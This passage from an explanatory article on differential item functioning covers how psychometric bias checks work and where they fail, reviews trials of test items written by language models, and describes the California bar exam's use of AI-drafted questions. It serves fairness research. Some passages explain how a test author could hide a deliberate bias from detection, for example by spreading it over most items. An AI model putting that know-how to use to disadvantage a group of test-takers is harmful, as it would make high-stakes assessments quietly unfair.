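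Gabriel Wallin and Qi Huang's 2026 review, *Differential Item Functioning*, gives the same proof for a model in which some items separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others. In that model, the undetectable bias shifts each item in proportion to its sharpness.

### Forty items, three patterns of bias

Suppose a test has 40 items of difficulty 0, and everyone in both groups has ability 0. Reference-group members have a 50% chance of answering each item correctly and score 20 on average. If the pass mark is 20, about 56% of them pass. The table shows the results for equally able members of the focal group.

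| Items that are harder for the focal group | Average points lost | Focal pass rate | MH D-DIF, biased items | MH D-DIF, other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40, by 0.4 logits | 3.9 | 13% | 0 | none left |
| 20, by 0.8 logits | 3.8 | 14% | −0.94 | +0.94 |
| 10, by 0.8 logits | 1.9 | 33% | −1.41 | +0.47 |

In the model, a shift of 0.4 lowers the chance of a right answer from 50% to 40.1%, so the expected score on 40 biased items falls from 20 points to 16.05. A shift of 0.8 lowers the chance to 31.0%, so the expected loss on 20 biased items is 20 × 0.19 = 3.8 points. People of much higher or lower ability would lose less.

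The MH D-DIF values are approximate. In any real group abilities vary, and focal-group members with a given total are more able than reference-group members with the same total, because the biased items have pulled their totals down. The difference is roughly the average shift over all the items in the total, which can be written d̄. An item with a shift of dᵢ then shows

MH D-DIF ≈ −2.35 × (dᵢ − d̄)

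When half the items have a shift of 0.8, the average shift d̄ is 0.4. The biased items then have a value of −2.35 × 0.4 = −0.94, and the fair ones have a value of +0.94. The formula ignores small differences between score bands. A closer calculation for people with 18 right answers gives −0.98 and +0.94, so every item's true value is still in category A.

Real estimates would scatter around these values. With 300 people per group, the standard error is about 0.4, so about nine of the twenty biased items would fall beyond −1 and count as B items. About nine of the fair items would fall beyond +1. A reviewer would see about eighteen flagged items, half appearing to favour each group, and might well decide that the test was balanced. Refining the matching score would not help much, since it would remove similar numbers of biased and fair items.

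Ten biased items are easier to find. With 300 people per group, about eight of the ten would get at least a B label, though with 100 per group only about half would. Once the analyst removes some of them from the matching score, d̄ shrinks and the rest become easier to detect. When all ten are removed from the score, their true value is −1.88, well into the range for C items.

### Artificial DIF

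Fair items show positive values only because test-takers are matched on total score. As with the FAA questionnaire, focal-group members who do worse on some items than reference-group members with the same total must do better on others. Andrich and Hagquist (2012), in *Real and Artificial Differential Item Functioning*, called the first difference real and the second artificial, and pointed out that the Mantel-Haenszel procedure produces both.

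One recommended method is to deal with items one at a time. The analyst takes the item with the largest differential item functioning (DIF), treats it as two separate items, one for each group, and reruns the analysis, repeating these steps until no DIF remains. Hagquist and Andrich (2017), in *Recent advances in analysis of differential item functioning in health research*, applied this method to eight questions about headaches, low mood and similar complaints, answered by 11,068 Swedish pupils in grade 9. The first analysis flagged five questions. Girls reported more problems than expected on three of them, and boys did on the other two, which were about backache and sleep.

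After the researchers split the stomach-ache question and then, one at a time, the questions with the next largest DIF, the two questions that had leaned toward boys no longer showed DIF. A question about irritability, which had shown none at first, now did. All four questions they split leaned the same way, with girls reporting more. The gap between boys and girls on the whole scale shrank by 38%, from 0.578 to 0.359 logits.

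This shows that a single round of DIF analysis can flag fair items and miss faulty ones. But the smaller gap is correct only if the four questions left alone are the fair ones, and starting with the largest DIF does not guarantee that. According to a later note in Luppescu's *Real and Artifical DIF Detection Examined*, a different reference point can give a different item the largest DIF. In the forty-item test with half the items biased, whether the largest estimate belonged to a biased or a fair item would be more or less a matter of chance.

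### Why the answers cannot show which items are biased

Two descriptions fit that forty-item test equally well. In one, the groups are equally able and twenty items are 0.8 logits too hard for the focal group. In the other, the focal group is 0.8 logits less able and the other twenty items are 0.8 logits too easy for it. Both give the same log-odds for every item, so they predict the same answers. But correcting for the bias would mean adding points to the focal group's scores under the first description and subtracting them under the second.

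Psychometricians have known about this problem since at least 1981, when Janice Scheuneman wrote that the average bias across items becomes part of the apparent difference between groups. "What remains to be detected," she wrote, "is only the variation across items." In a 1993 chapter, Gregory Camilli argued against judging items by internal criteria, meaning scores from the same test, and raised the question in his title of whether such procedures obscure fairness issues. He called DIF *ipsative*, a term for measurements that compare a part only with other parts of the same whole.

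*A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) uses a hypothetical example to show how this can affect a pass mark. Two groups of pupils, one at the end of primary school and the other at the start of secondary school, take three arithmetic items. The first is 365 − 277, the second requires knowing which operation to do first, and the third involves adding fractions. The difference in difficulty between the second and third items is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of the first relative to the other two changes.

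One analyst might trust the second and third items because they agree with each other and form the majority. Another might trust the subtraction item because both age groups have learned subtraction. The two analyses fit the data equally well, but half of the secondary pupils reach the pass mark under the first and only about 10% do under the second.

Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, conclude that differential item functioning (DIF) is a property of pairs of items. The data can show that the gap in difficulty between two items differs between groups, but not which item causes the difference. In their data on 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers, three standard DIF tests each flagged four of six items when comparing people from vocational and secondary schools. After Bechger and Maris removed two of the four, the other two no longer showed DIF,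 but an item that had not been flagged before now did.

A test that compares pairs of items would find the two sets of twenty in the forty-item example, but it would not show which set is fair. When all forty items have the same shift, no pair differs, so the test detects nothing. Any remedy needs information beyond the answers to the forty items.

### Anchor items from an independent author

The most direct addition is a set of *anchor items*, which the analyst assumes are free of DIF and uses to put both groups on one scale. Suppose a test has ten fair anchors and forty items that are all 0.4 logits too hard for the focal group. If the analyst sets the anchors' difficulties equal in both groups, the 0.4-logit shift appears in the other forty items. Even with 100 people per group, the standard error of the average shift would be roughly 0.1 logits, so the bias would be about four standard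 errors from zero.

The results depend on the anchors being fair. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items. The first three are fair, but the fourth is 0.6 logits too easy for the focal group and the fifth is 0.8 logits too easy. An analyst who picks the fifth as the anchor will find no DIF in it, because the method assumes there is none. The three fair items will appear 0.8 logits too hard for the focal group, and the group's estimated ability will be 0.8 logits too high. The model will fit exactly as well as it would with a fair anchor.

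Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl (2015), in *A Framework for Anchor Methods and an Iterative Forward Approach*, call the choice of anchors a major challenge. More anchors link the groups more precisely, but they also raise the chance of including a faulty one. Many procedures pick anchors from the test's own data, but they cannot solve the problem here, because forty items shifted by the same amount look like forty perfect anchors.

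When a language model writes a test, the anchors should come from someone who did not use that model or its instructions. Items from the same pipeline would probably share its style, and the analysis measures only the difference between the new items' shift and the anchors' shift. If the anchors lean by 0.1 in the same direction, a shift of 0.4 will look like 0.3.

Items from an older test are convenient anchors, but past selection may have biased them towards the higher-scoring group, as Rosner suspected of the SAT. The anchors must also measure the same construct as the new items. If the anchors are bare calculations and the new items are word problems, a gap between the two sets might reflect reading skill that the test is supposed to measure.

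### Robust scaling and the majority assumption

When no particular items are known to be fair, an analyst can instead assume that most of them are. *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2024) builds on this assumption. The procedure first fits the model to each group separately, so that each item gives its own estimate of the distance between the groups. With ten biased items out of forty, thirty items show no difference between the groups and ten show the focal group 0.8 logits behind. A plain average of these estimates would be 0.2 logits. Halpin's estimator gives outlying items less weight, and the furthest ones none, so its estimate is near 0 and the ten biased items show their full shift of 0.8 logits.

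In simulations of a 16-item test, every biased item was 0.5 logits harder for the same group. The method kept false flags at an acceptable rate until seven items were biased. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure did about as well when few items were biased but deteriorated sooner. Halpin also cites earlier work in which two-stage refinement flagged too many fair items once about a quarter of the items leaned the same way, as in the ten-item case.

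The method works only when fewer than half the items are biased. In a forty-item test with twenty biased items, neither the biased nor the fair items are the majority. With twenty-one biased items, the nineteen fair ones become the outliers and appear to favour the focal group. If all forty are biased, no item stands out. Another approach estimates every item's DIF at once and penalises large values so that most shrink to zero, but it also relies on an assumption about the pattern of bias.

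According to Bechger and Maris, the belief that biased items are a minority is an opinion that no data can confirm. The same item could show DIF in one test but not in another where most items share its fault. Bechger and colleagues found no majority in real data either. They compared 12-year-olds who took a 15-item intelligence test on a computer with others who took it on paper, and the items fell into clusters of seven, five and three.

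The majority assumption is often reasonable for ordinary tests by several writers, because their individual quirks are unlikely to lean the same way. It is much weaker when a single model writes the items from a single prompt. Anyone who wants to hide a deliberate bias from robust scaling need only put it in more than half the items.

### Bundles of items and whole-test scores

SIBTEST, which Robin Shealy and William Stout introduced in 1993, can test a group of suspect items together. The analyst proceeds as follows:

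1. Divide the test into a suspect *bundle* and a *matching subtest* that should be fair.
2. Sort people into bands by their score on the matching subtest.
3. In each band, compare the groups' average scores on the bundle. A correction is needed because scores include luck, so members of a less able group are on average somewhat less able than others with the same observed score.
4. Average the differences, weighted by the share of people in each band.

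In the case with twenty biased items, the correct bundle would show a gap of nearly four points, with a standard error of less than half a point for 100 people per group. With the same sample, an analyst could barely detect bias in single items, so bundles are a good way to find many small shifts in the same direction. The analyst should choose the bundle on grounds independent of the answers being tested, for example by grouping all the items with long sentences. If items are chosen because they showed DIF in those answers, the bundle will show DIF when tested on the same answers.

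SIBTEST still needs a fair matching subtest. If the analyst matches on the biased half by mistake, the fair half will seem to favour the focal group. If all forty items have the same shift, every bundle looks fair.

Humphry and Montuoro (2021), in *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests*, show how much the choice of comparison matters. They analysed a reasoning test that 1,604 Australian year 10 pupils had taken, after removing eight poor items. They examined the verbal and non-verbal parts as separate tests, then compared each part with pupils' results on the whole test.

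| Part of the test | Items favouring boys / girls, analysed alone | Items favouring boys / girls, compared with the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Non-verbal (34 items) | 16 / 17 | 22 / 12 |
| Verbal (30 items) | 13 / 16 | 6 / 23 |

The same non-verbal items looked balanced when analysed on their own but seemed to favour boys when analysed with a wider set of items. That doesn't prove they are unfair to girls, because the groups may differ in the skill being tested, as with Zieky's geometry questions.

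*Differential test functioning* is the combined effect of all the items on the total score. For people of ability θ it is

D(θ) = Σ [P(item i right | θ, focal) − P(item i right | θ, reference)]

A whole-test comparison is the natural check for many small biases if the common scale is trustworthy. On a fair scale, D(0) is about −3.8 in the half-biased test. But if the analyst sets the scale by assuming that the forty items are equally hard on average for both groups, the positive and negative differences cancel and D(0) is about zero. Humphry and Montuoro criticize an established whole-test method for this problem. The method estimates item difficulties separately in each group and then gives both sets the same average, which removes any shift the items have in common.

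### Comparing scores with a later outcome

An analyst can also leave the test altogether and look at what people do afterwards. Wright, Mead and Draba (1976), in *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model*, distinguish such external criteria of bias from internal ones, and cite studies of whether test scores predict success at college, including one by Anne Cleary from 1968. Cleary's approach uses a regression of the outcome Y on the test score T and group membership G:

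Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂G + β₃TG

If the same regression line fits both groups, β₂ and β₃ are zero and the test has no *predictive bias*. If focal-group members later do better than reference-group members with the same score, the test has understated what the focal group can do. Unlike DIF analysis, this comparison can reveal a shift common to all items.

How clearly it does so depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability. Call it ρ. Suppose that the outcome depends on ability in the same way for everyone, and put the test score on the ability scale, with a standard deviation of 1 for ability in each group. At equal scores, the focal group's advantage in the outcome is

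ρd + (1 − ρ)(μF − μR)

where μF and μR are the groups' true average abilities. With a reliability of .85, a shift of 0.4 and no true difference, the advantage is 0.34. If ability explains a quarter of the variation in the outcome, about 430 people per group are enough to detect this four times out of five.

Because of the second term, a fair test can appear to favor the focal group. If that group really is half a standard deviation less able, the formula gives −0.075 for a fair test. A bias of about 0.09 against the group would cancel this out and go unnoticed.

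Like the FAA's job ratings, outcomes can also be biased, and they usually exist only for people who passed. If supervisors underrated the focal group by 0.34, this bias would hide the shift of 0.4 completely. Outcomes can take years to collect, so an employer would learn about the problem long after using the test, and would still not know which items to change.

### Randomised versions of the same item

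An experiment can avoid most of these difficulties. The test developer writes two versions of an item that differ only in a suspect feature, such as plain and wordy phrasing, and randomly assigns each test taker one of them. Within both the focal and reference groups, the people who get each version are then equally able on average, so no matching is necessary. Bechger and Maris note that groups formed at random would show no systematic difference, let alone DIF. If the wordy version lowers the success rate by ten percentage points in the focal group and two in the reference group, the phrasing lowers the focal group's success rate by an extra eight points.

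The Rasch model shows why this works when DIF analysis fails. Let the focal group's shift be d₁ on the wordy version and d₂ on the plain one. The difference in log-odds between the versions for a focal-group member is

[θ − (b + d₁)] − [θ − (b + d₂)] = d₂ − d₁

Ability cancels out, so a group's lower ability can no longer be mistaken for bias in an item. The same comparison in the reference group shows whether one version is harder for everyone.

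If the developer suspects the whole test, they can give half of each group all forty items in the plain version and the other half the wordy version. If abilities in each group have a standard deviation of one logit, each of the four sets would need roughly 220 people to detect a shift of 0.4 logits four times out of five. Detecting the same shift in a single item would take more than 1,100 people in each set.

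Curley and Schmitt's rewritten SAT questions were an early step toward this method, and a language model makes the second version easy to produce. The method works only if someone has guessed the right feature to vary. It also measures only the difference between the versions, so it misses any bias they share. If the same model writes both, the plain version may be only a little less wordy than the other. Someone should also check that the rewrite still tests the same skill.

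### Small, intersecting and unlabelled groups

All of this assumes that the analyst is comparing the right groups. Suppose an item lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points for multilingual girls and has no effect on anyone else. If multilingual girls make up a tenth of all girls, the average effect on girls is only two points. Judging by Paek's simulations, a comparison of 500 girls with 500 boys would almost certainly miss a gap that small.

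Analysing every combination of characteristics separately soon becomes impractical. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and two language backgrounds make twenty groups. If the smallest group makes up 1% of test-takers, the developer needs 30,000 people to get 300 from that group. Comparing the other nineteen groups with one reference group on forty items requires 760 statistical tests, and about 38 would reach the 5% significance level by chance if no item had DIF.

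Wallin and Huang describe a simpler model, which Ren and colleagues published in 2026. It predicts an item's difficulty for each combination of sex, ethnicity and language from their separate effects, then adds a deviation specific to that combination. The model pulls estimates for small groups towards the prediction from the separate effects, which makes them steadier but tends to understate a real, unusual disadvantage in a very small group. A zero deviation does not mean that the item is fair to a group, because its members can still do badly when two separate disadvantages add up.

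Sometimes nobody has recorded the relevant characteristic at all. Test-takers may decline to state their race, as many of the FAA's applicants did, or the bias may depend on a dialect that no form asks about. Wallin, Chen and Moustaki (2023), in *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items*, try to infer both the groups and the biased items from the answers. Their model treats each person as belonging to one of several hidden classes. Each class has its own distribution of abilities, and an item can be harder for one class than for another. The computer repeatedly updates two sets of estimates, each person's probability of belonging to each class and each item's shift for each class. It looks for values that make

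−log-likelihood + λ Σ |shift|

as small as possible. The first part rewards a good fit to the answers. The second penalises DIF, with a strength λ that the analyst has to choose, and pushes many of the shifts to exactly zero. The items left at zero act as anchors.

This approach doesn't need labels, but it still assumes that DIF is limited to some of the items. If every item is harder for a hidden class by the same amount, the model will estimate lower ability for its members, just as ordinary DIF analysis would. A hidden class also may not correspond to any social group. It may consist of people who ran out of time, and Wallin and Huang cite earlier work in which hidden classes matched the recorded characteristic only weakly. To learn whether a class reflects dialect, schooling or haste, an analyst has to collect information about at least some of its likely members.

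## Field trials of AI-written items: TIMSS in Poland and the Duolingo English Test

The biased tests in the last section were hypothetical. To learn whether language models write items with DIF, researchers have to give AI-written and human-written items to the same kinds of people and compare the results. Few have done this. In *A review of automatic item generation techniques leveraging large language models*, Tan, Armoush and colleagues (2025) reviewed 60 studies up to August 2023 and found that many did not report how the generated items performed as measurements.

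The most detailed comparison is in *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, by Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues. They gave about 1,200 fourth-grade pupils in Poland a mix of items written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and original items from TIMSS, an international survey of mathematics and science in schools. Two AI-written items and two original ones showed gender DIF. Each item received too few answers for the trial to reliably detect anything but very large DIF, so the equal counts are weak evidence that the two kinds of items perform equally well.

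### How the Polish trial worked

The researchers wanted to know what a widely available model could do without much human help. Each request to GPT-4o specified the subject, the topic and the kind of thinking required, and most requests included three real TIMSS items as examples. The researchers corrected obvious errors such as misspellings and threw out items that had no right answer or contained false statements. They also removed near-duplicates, which made up about a tenth of what the model wrote. GPT-4o also drafted the scoring guidelines for its items, and the researchers checked them.

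The final set had 96 AI-written items. A third came from a simple prompt, a third from a prompt for more challenging items, and a third from an earlier batch, chosen because subject experts had rated them highly. The researchers added 96 original items from the 2011, 2015 and 2019 rounds of TIMSS.

192 items were too many for a child to answer in one sitting, so the team divided them into 16 blocks, eight AI-written and eight original, and combined the blocks into 16 booklets. Every booklet had two mathematics blocks and two science blocks. Half the booklets mixed AI-written and original blocks, a quarter had only AI-written blocks, and a quarter had only original ones. Each block appeared in four booklets, so about 300 pupils received each item.

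In autumn 2024, 1,397 pupils at 36 schools in southern Poland started the test. The team discarded 196 records, mostly because pupils had not finished, had rushed, had left the test window or had started late. That left 604 boys and 597 girls. The team also dropped an AI-written item that nobody answered correctly and an original item with a technical fault, leaving 95 of each kind.

### Four science items with gender DIF

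The researchers used logistic regression and tested β₂ and β₃ together to check for both uniform and non-uniform DIF. Pupils had taken different booklets, so their total scores were not comparable. The researchers instead matched pupils on an ability estimate calculated from both kinds of item.

For an item without DIF, the test statistic exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. But with 95 items in each subject, about five would exceed it by chance. The team therefore applied *Holm's correction*, which works as follows:

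1. Rank the items in a subject by p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the item has no DIF.
2. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 95, the next with 0.05 ÷ 94, and so on.
3. Stop at the first item that misses its limit, and flag only the items before it.

This keeps the chance of any false flag in a subject to about 5%, but it also sets a much higher threshold for the statistic, about 15.1. Four items exceeded it, all in science.

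| Author | Topic | Harder for | Test statistic | Change in R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Staying healthy | Boys | 19.69 | .058 |
| GPT-4o | Electrical conductivity | Girls | 17.99 | .051 |
| TIMSS | Electrical conductivity | Girls | 17.64 | .051 |
| TIMSS | Electrical conductivity | Girls | 17.06 | .049 |

The last column measures how much better the model fits once it includes gender. On the scale the researchers used, values from .035 count as moderate and values from .07 as large.

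The topic seems to matter more than who wrote the item. Human writers and GPT-4o both produced conductivity questions that girls found harder than equally able boys did. The model may have reproduced a pattern in the TIMSS examples in its prompts, or the topic may have the same effect whoever writes the question. Conductivity is a proper part of school science, so these items may be no more unfair than Zieky's geometry questions.

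Repetition is a less obvious risk. Muszyński and colleagues report that GPT-4o kept producing variations of the same item, for example on electrical conductance. Three of its conductance questions overlapped so much that a pupil's answer to one helped predict the answer to another, even after accounting for ability. If questions on a topic favour boys and a model keeps producing them, the whole test can favour boys without anyone intending it, even if each question is legitimate.

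Expert review did not prevent the DIF either. One of the two flagged AI-written items came from the batch that experts had rated highly, but the experts were judging usefulness, correctness and difficulty, not gender bias.

### The AI items' other faults

The AI-written items were clearly worse in other ways. The table combines both subjects.

| Problem | AI-written items (96) | Original items (95) |
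|---|---|---|
| Too easy or too difficult | 32 | 5 |
| Strong pupils did worse than weak ones | 4 | 0 |
| Barely separated strong pupils from weak ones | 11 | 6 |
| Poor fit to the statistical model | 11 | 5 |
| A wrong option that almost nobody chose | 16 | 23 |
| Gender DIF | 2 | 2 |
| At least one problem | 55 | 37 |

Mathematics items tended to be too easy and science items too difficult. Asking for more challenging items did not reliably produce them. Some of GPT-4o's drafts were absurd. In one, pupils had to find the biggest number they could add to 84 and still get a multiple of 4, but there is no biggest one.

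The researchers point out that the comparison puts GPT-4o's items at a disadvantage, because TIMSS items go through years of expert editing and trials and GPT-4o's had almost none. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they would not necessarily produce less DIF, since the carefully edited TIMSS items had some too.

### What the trial could have missed

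About 150 boys and 150 girls received each item. In the first section's worked example, a sample of that size gave MH D-DIF a standard error of about 0.58. This is enough for a rough estimate of how often the Polish analysis would flag an item of medium difficulty with uniform DIF:

| True MH D-DIF (absolute value) | Success rates of equally able pupils | Flagged without correction | Flagged with Holm's correction |
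|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 55% and 45% | 32% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 58% and 42% | 63% | 13% |
| 2.2 | 61% and 39% | 93% | 51% |
| 2.7 | 64% and 36% | 99% | 81% |

The analysis would therefore miss an item exactly at ETS's threshold for large DIF about seven times out of eight. If a dozen of the AI-written items had been that biased, it would probably have flagged only one or two. To detect such an item four times out of five under the same correction, the trial would have needed about 480 boys and 480 girls per item, or roughly 3,800 pupils in total with the same booklets.

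Holm's correction is a sensible choice for someone who wants to avoid accusing good items. It is a poor choice for someone searching for hidden bias, who would rather look at a few false alarms than miss a real problem. The full results for all 190 items allow other ways of counting:

| Items with | AI-written (95) | Original (95) |
|---|---|---|
| DIF significant after Holm's correction | 2 | 2 |
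| DIF significant at 5%, no correction | 13 | 20 |
| Change in R² of .035 or more, significant or not | 7 | 5 |
| Change in R² of .07 or more, significant or not | 3 | 0 |

About five items would fall in each column of the second row by chance alone. The actual counts suggest that both sets contain gender DIF beyond the four flagged items, but not that GPT-4o's items have more of it. These counts are better evidence than the two-against-two result, though a third of the AI-written items were far too easy or too hard for the pupils, which makes DIF harder to detect.

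The last row points the other way but is less reliable. Its three items had larger effects than any flagged item but did not reach significance. Their effects are large relative to their test statistics, which suggests that almost everyone got these items right or almost everyone got them wrong, in which case a handful of answers can change R² a lot. Two of the three were science items that would have been significant without the correction, and a developer should test those two again on more pupils before using them.

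The trial tested for bias only by gender. Schools left out pupils who were not native speakers of Polish, so the trial could not show whether GPT-4o's wording was harder for them. Pupils reported how many books they had at home, a common indicator of family background, so the researchers could run the same analysis to compare pupils from richer and poorer homes.

They could also use the mixed booklets, which about 610 pupils took, to look for a bias shared by all the AI-written items, with the original items as anchors. If girls did worse than boys on the AI-written blocks relative to the original blocks, the trial should be able to detect a shift of about a quarter of a logit in each subject, or roughly six percentage points on each item. A bias in a single item would have to be much larger to be detected.

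### Duolingo's comparison

Duolingo made an earlier comparison on its English test, which people take to prove their English for high-stakes purposes. Its researchers reported in 2023 that human-written and AI-written content had similar amounts of DIF overall, but different amounts for certain groups. People had reviewed both kinds of content for fairness before the company used it. The researchers looked only at uniform DIF. One of their comparisons used the test-taker's operating system as a rough indicator of wealth, because Mac users tend to be better off.

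The total can stay similar even when one group is worse off. Suppose a human-written set and an AI-written set each have ten items in a hundred that show DIF. In the human-written set, the ten are spread over several groups, but eight of the ten flagged items in the AI-written set disadvantage speakers of one language. Switching to the AI-written set leaves the count at ten but puts those speakers at a greater disadvantage.

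The researchers concluded that human reviewers cannot spot every bias in advance, whoever wrote the content, and recommended choosing reviewers as diverse as the test-takers. This may help, but probably not much, judging by how rarely ACT's diverse panels can explain an item's DIF.

In *Exploring AI-Enabled Test Practice, Affect, and Test Outcomes in Language Assessment*, members of the same research group (Burstein, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025) later analysed data from 25,969 people and found that those who took one to three AI-generated practice tests had higher scores and more confidence. The study was not about DIF, but its findings suggest checking whether one group practises more on AI-written material. If so, that group's members may find AI-written exam items more familiar than equally able people in other groups do.

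### Testing features instead of items in Luxembourg

A trial can detect much smaller biases if it pools all the items that share a feature. In *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025) did this with Luxembourg's national school tests. They used templates, not a language model, to generate 612 mathematics items from 48 item models. The items relied mostly on pictures, because many pupils in Luxembourg are not fluent in the language of instruction. In all, 35,058 pupils in grades 1, 3 and 5 took part.

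For each template, teachers and psychologists decided which features should affect difficulty (the radicals) and which should not (the incidentals). The setting shown in the picture was supposed to be incidental. The researchers then asked whether any feature helped or hurt a particular group, which they call *differential radical functioning*. The idea can be written as

difficulty of item i for group G = Σ (wₖ + δₖG) × xᵢₖ

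Here xᵢₖ shows whether item i has feature k, wₖ is the feature's usual effect on difficulty, and δₖG is its extra effect for group G. If every δ is zero, each feature has the same effect on difficulty for every group.

The meaning of a nonzero δ depends on the feature. If one group has particular trouble with additions that cross a ten, such as 27 + 5, its pupils may need more teaching on that skill. If the group has trouble whenever the picture shows a certain setting, the setting is probably the problem.

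Difficulty depended mainly on the features that were supposed to matter, but the setting also had an effect, especially in the early grades. Sonnleitner and colleagues found meaningful differences by cultural background that did not depend on how well pupils knew the language. The differences linked to settings disappeared as pupils got older. Experts had screened the settings for cultural bias and had started from items with no known DIF, so careful preparation was again not enough. The result also shows that removing most of the words from an item does not make it culturally neutral.

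Pooling helps for the same reason that testing items in bundles does. Suppose 20 items share a setting, each has 150 answers per group, as in Poland, and the setting has the same effect on all of them. The standard error falls from 0.58 for one item to about 0.58 ÷ √20, or 0.13, for the setting. A shift of 0.4 on the ETS scale would then be about three standard errors from zero, even though each item alone would normally get an A label.

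Developers could do the same with items from a language model by labelling each one's setting, length and sentence structure. Research on ordinary items suggests some features to start with. *Investigating Differential Item Functioning (DIF) in the eTIMSS 2019 Math Assessment* links gender DIF to features such as the number of clauses in a question and whether it has a real-world context. The links were not consistent between regular items and a newer type of problem-solving item, so developers would have to check them again for AI-written items. The method also tests only labelled features.

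### Trials that did not test for DIF

Several other trials are sometimes relevant to fairness but tested something different. *Psychometric comparison of AI-assisted and traditional assessment item development* (Ouazzani, 2026) studied the first part of the Certified Internal Auditor exam, which candidates take worldwide. Items written with AI assistance were easier than traditional ones and had fewer plausible wrong options, but separated strong from weak candidates about equally well. The difference in difficulty remained after Ouazzani accounted for region.

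This last result provides little evidence about regional bias. AI-assisted items could be ten percentage points easier in one region and no easier in another, and still be easier on average after adjusting for each region's overall performance. To test for bias, an analyst must match candidates on ability and check whether the difference in difficulty between AI-assisted and other items varies by region.

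In *Rasch-based comparison of items created with and without generative AI*, Ruiz-Mendoza and Pedroza-Zúñiga (2025) tried 28 language items from ChatGPT-4 on 2,263 university applicants at the Autonomous University of Baja California in Mexico. As evidence against gender bias, they report that women and men had nearly the same average score (997.8 and 1,000.7). This comparison measures impact rather than DIF, and the AI-written items could not have affected the averages because they were unscored trial items. Each item had nearly 400 answers, enough for at least a rough DIF analysis.

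Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, ran what they call a DIF check on a test written by GPT-4o and taken by 45 university students. They compared students above the median ability with those below it, so the result does not show whether any social group was at a disadvantage. The two items they flagged may have other faults.

### AI-written personality questions

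The least favourable result for AI comes from personality questionnaires of the kind employers use. In *Comparison of AI and Human-Generated Item Performance*, Belwalkar, Curnow and Campbell (2025) had ChatGPT-4 write 135 statements about learning agility, proactivity and self-regulation. They gave these and 126 human-written statements to 686 people, who rated how well each one described them. A "much larger proportion" of the AI-written statements than of the human-written ones showed demographic differences, including differences between people who did and did not speak English as their first language.

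There are two reasons for caution. The human-written statements came from published questionnaires that had already proved valid and reliable, so earlier testing had probably removed many weak statements. Comparing fresh drafts from both sources would have been fairer. Also, about 93% of participants gave English as their first language, leaving fewer than 50 in the other group. Belwalkar and colleagues do not say how many statements they flagged, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference could be chance.

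Still, the finding is plausible. About a fifth of the AI-written statements did not fit the trait they were meant to measure, and such statements can easily measure something else that differs between groups. ChatGPT-4 also made statements negative just by adding "not", and these may be harder to follow in a second language.

Wu and Yang (2025) had OpenAI's o3 reword a 50-item personality questionnaire to make flattering answers less tempting, and 203 people completed either the old or the new version. The link between answers and a measure of wanting to look good weakened for several items, but not consistently. The study compared wordings rather than groups of people, so it does not show whether the rewording helped one group more than another.

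### Why similar DIF counts cannot rule out a hidden bias

The Polish and Duolingo results are modest evidence about emergent bias. In those trials, models given ordinary instructions did not write items with much more DIF than human-written ones. Stereotypes in a model's training data therefore don't automatically produce a lot of DIF, at least between boys and girls in school mathematics and science. The personality study is a reason not to assume this holds for every kind of test.

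None of these trials included an author who was trying to put one group at a disadvantage. They measured what a model writes when someone asks it for good items. A person with a different aim would use different instructions or keep different drafts, and could also take the detection limits into account. In the Polish trial, an item with a true MH D-DIF of −1 would have had about a 2% chance of being flagged. Even with a perfectly fair matching score, there would have been about a 60% chance that none of twenty such items was flagged. Together, the twenty items would lower the score of an equally able member of the focal group by nearly two marks.

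A count of flagged items also doesn't show which sex each item favoured. Of the two flagged AI-written items in Poland, one favoured boys and the other favoured girls, while both flagged originals favoured boys. Muszyński and colleagues report the direction of DIF only for those four items. For the other 186 they report only its size, so readers cannot check whether many small differences favour the same sex. Researchers publishing such trials should report the direction for every item, including those that pass.

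The Polish results suggest that an author who wanted to favour boys might only need to ask the model for more items on electrical conductivity. Reviewers could defend each item as ordinary school science, and the clearest sign of a problem would be that the test had more of them than its plan called for.

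## AI-drafted questions on the California bar exam of February 2025

The California bar exam of February 2025 used AI-drafted questions to help decide who may practise law in the state, whereas the Polish pupils had nothing to lose if GPT-4o's questions were unfair. ACS Ventures, a consulting firm that analyses exam results for the State Bar of California, drafted 29 of the 200 multiple-choice questions with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and 23 of those 29 counted towards scores. The State Bar, which licenses the state's lawyers, disclosed this only in April. The published statistics suggest that many of these questions measured legal knowledge poorly, but they cannot show whether the questions were fair to different groups.

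### How the questions got into the exam

California used to buy its multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which does not allow people to take its tests remotely. The State Bar wanted to offer a remote exam to save money, so in August 2024 it hired Kaplan, a test-preparation company, to write new questions. This left six months to write and check them. The NCBE may take up to three years to do the same, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026).

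The State Bar also reused questions written for its exam for first-year law students, which covers contracts, criminal law and torts. In October, its staff noticed that these questions left out several required topics, including the Fourth Amendment and other parts of criminal procedure. They assumed Kaplan had no time to write the missing questions and asked ACS instead. ACS had already drafted 14 questions with ChatGPT for a trial exam in November, and the State Bar used 11 of those on the February exam.

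ACS wrote prompts for the missing topics, ran them through ChatGPT and put the resulting questions into a standard format. It did not check the questions for legal accuracy, bias or suitability for new lawyers, but left that to later reviewers, according to the State Bar's petition to the California Supreme Court, *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*.

Kaplan's contract, reproduced in the State Bar of California's *Appendix of Exhibits in Support of Request*, allowed only minimal AI-generated content. Kaplan had to disclose in writing any use of AI and keep records of it for four years after the contract ended. The clause was mainly meant to protect copyright, but such records would also help anyone looking for bias. ACS's contract had no such clause. State Bar staff did not tell their executive director or governing bodies about the AI-drafted questions, and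 an official later told the auditor that nobody still working there could say who had decided to ask ACS for them.

### What counts as a performance issue

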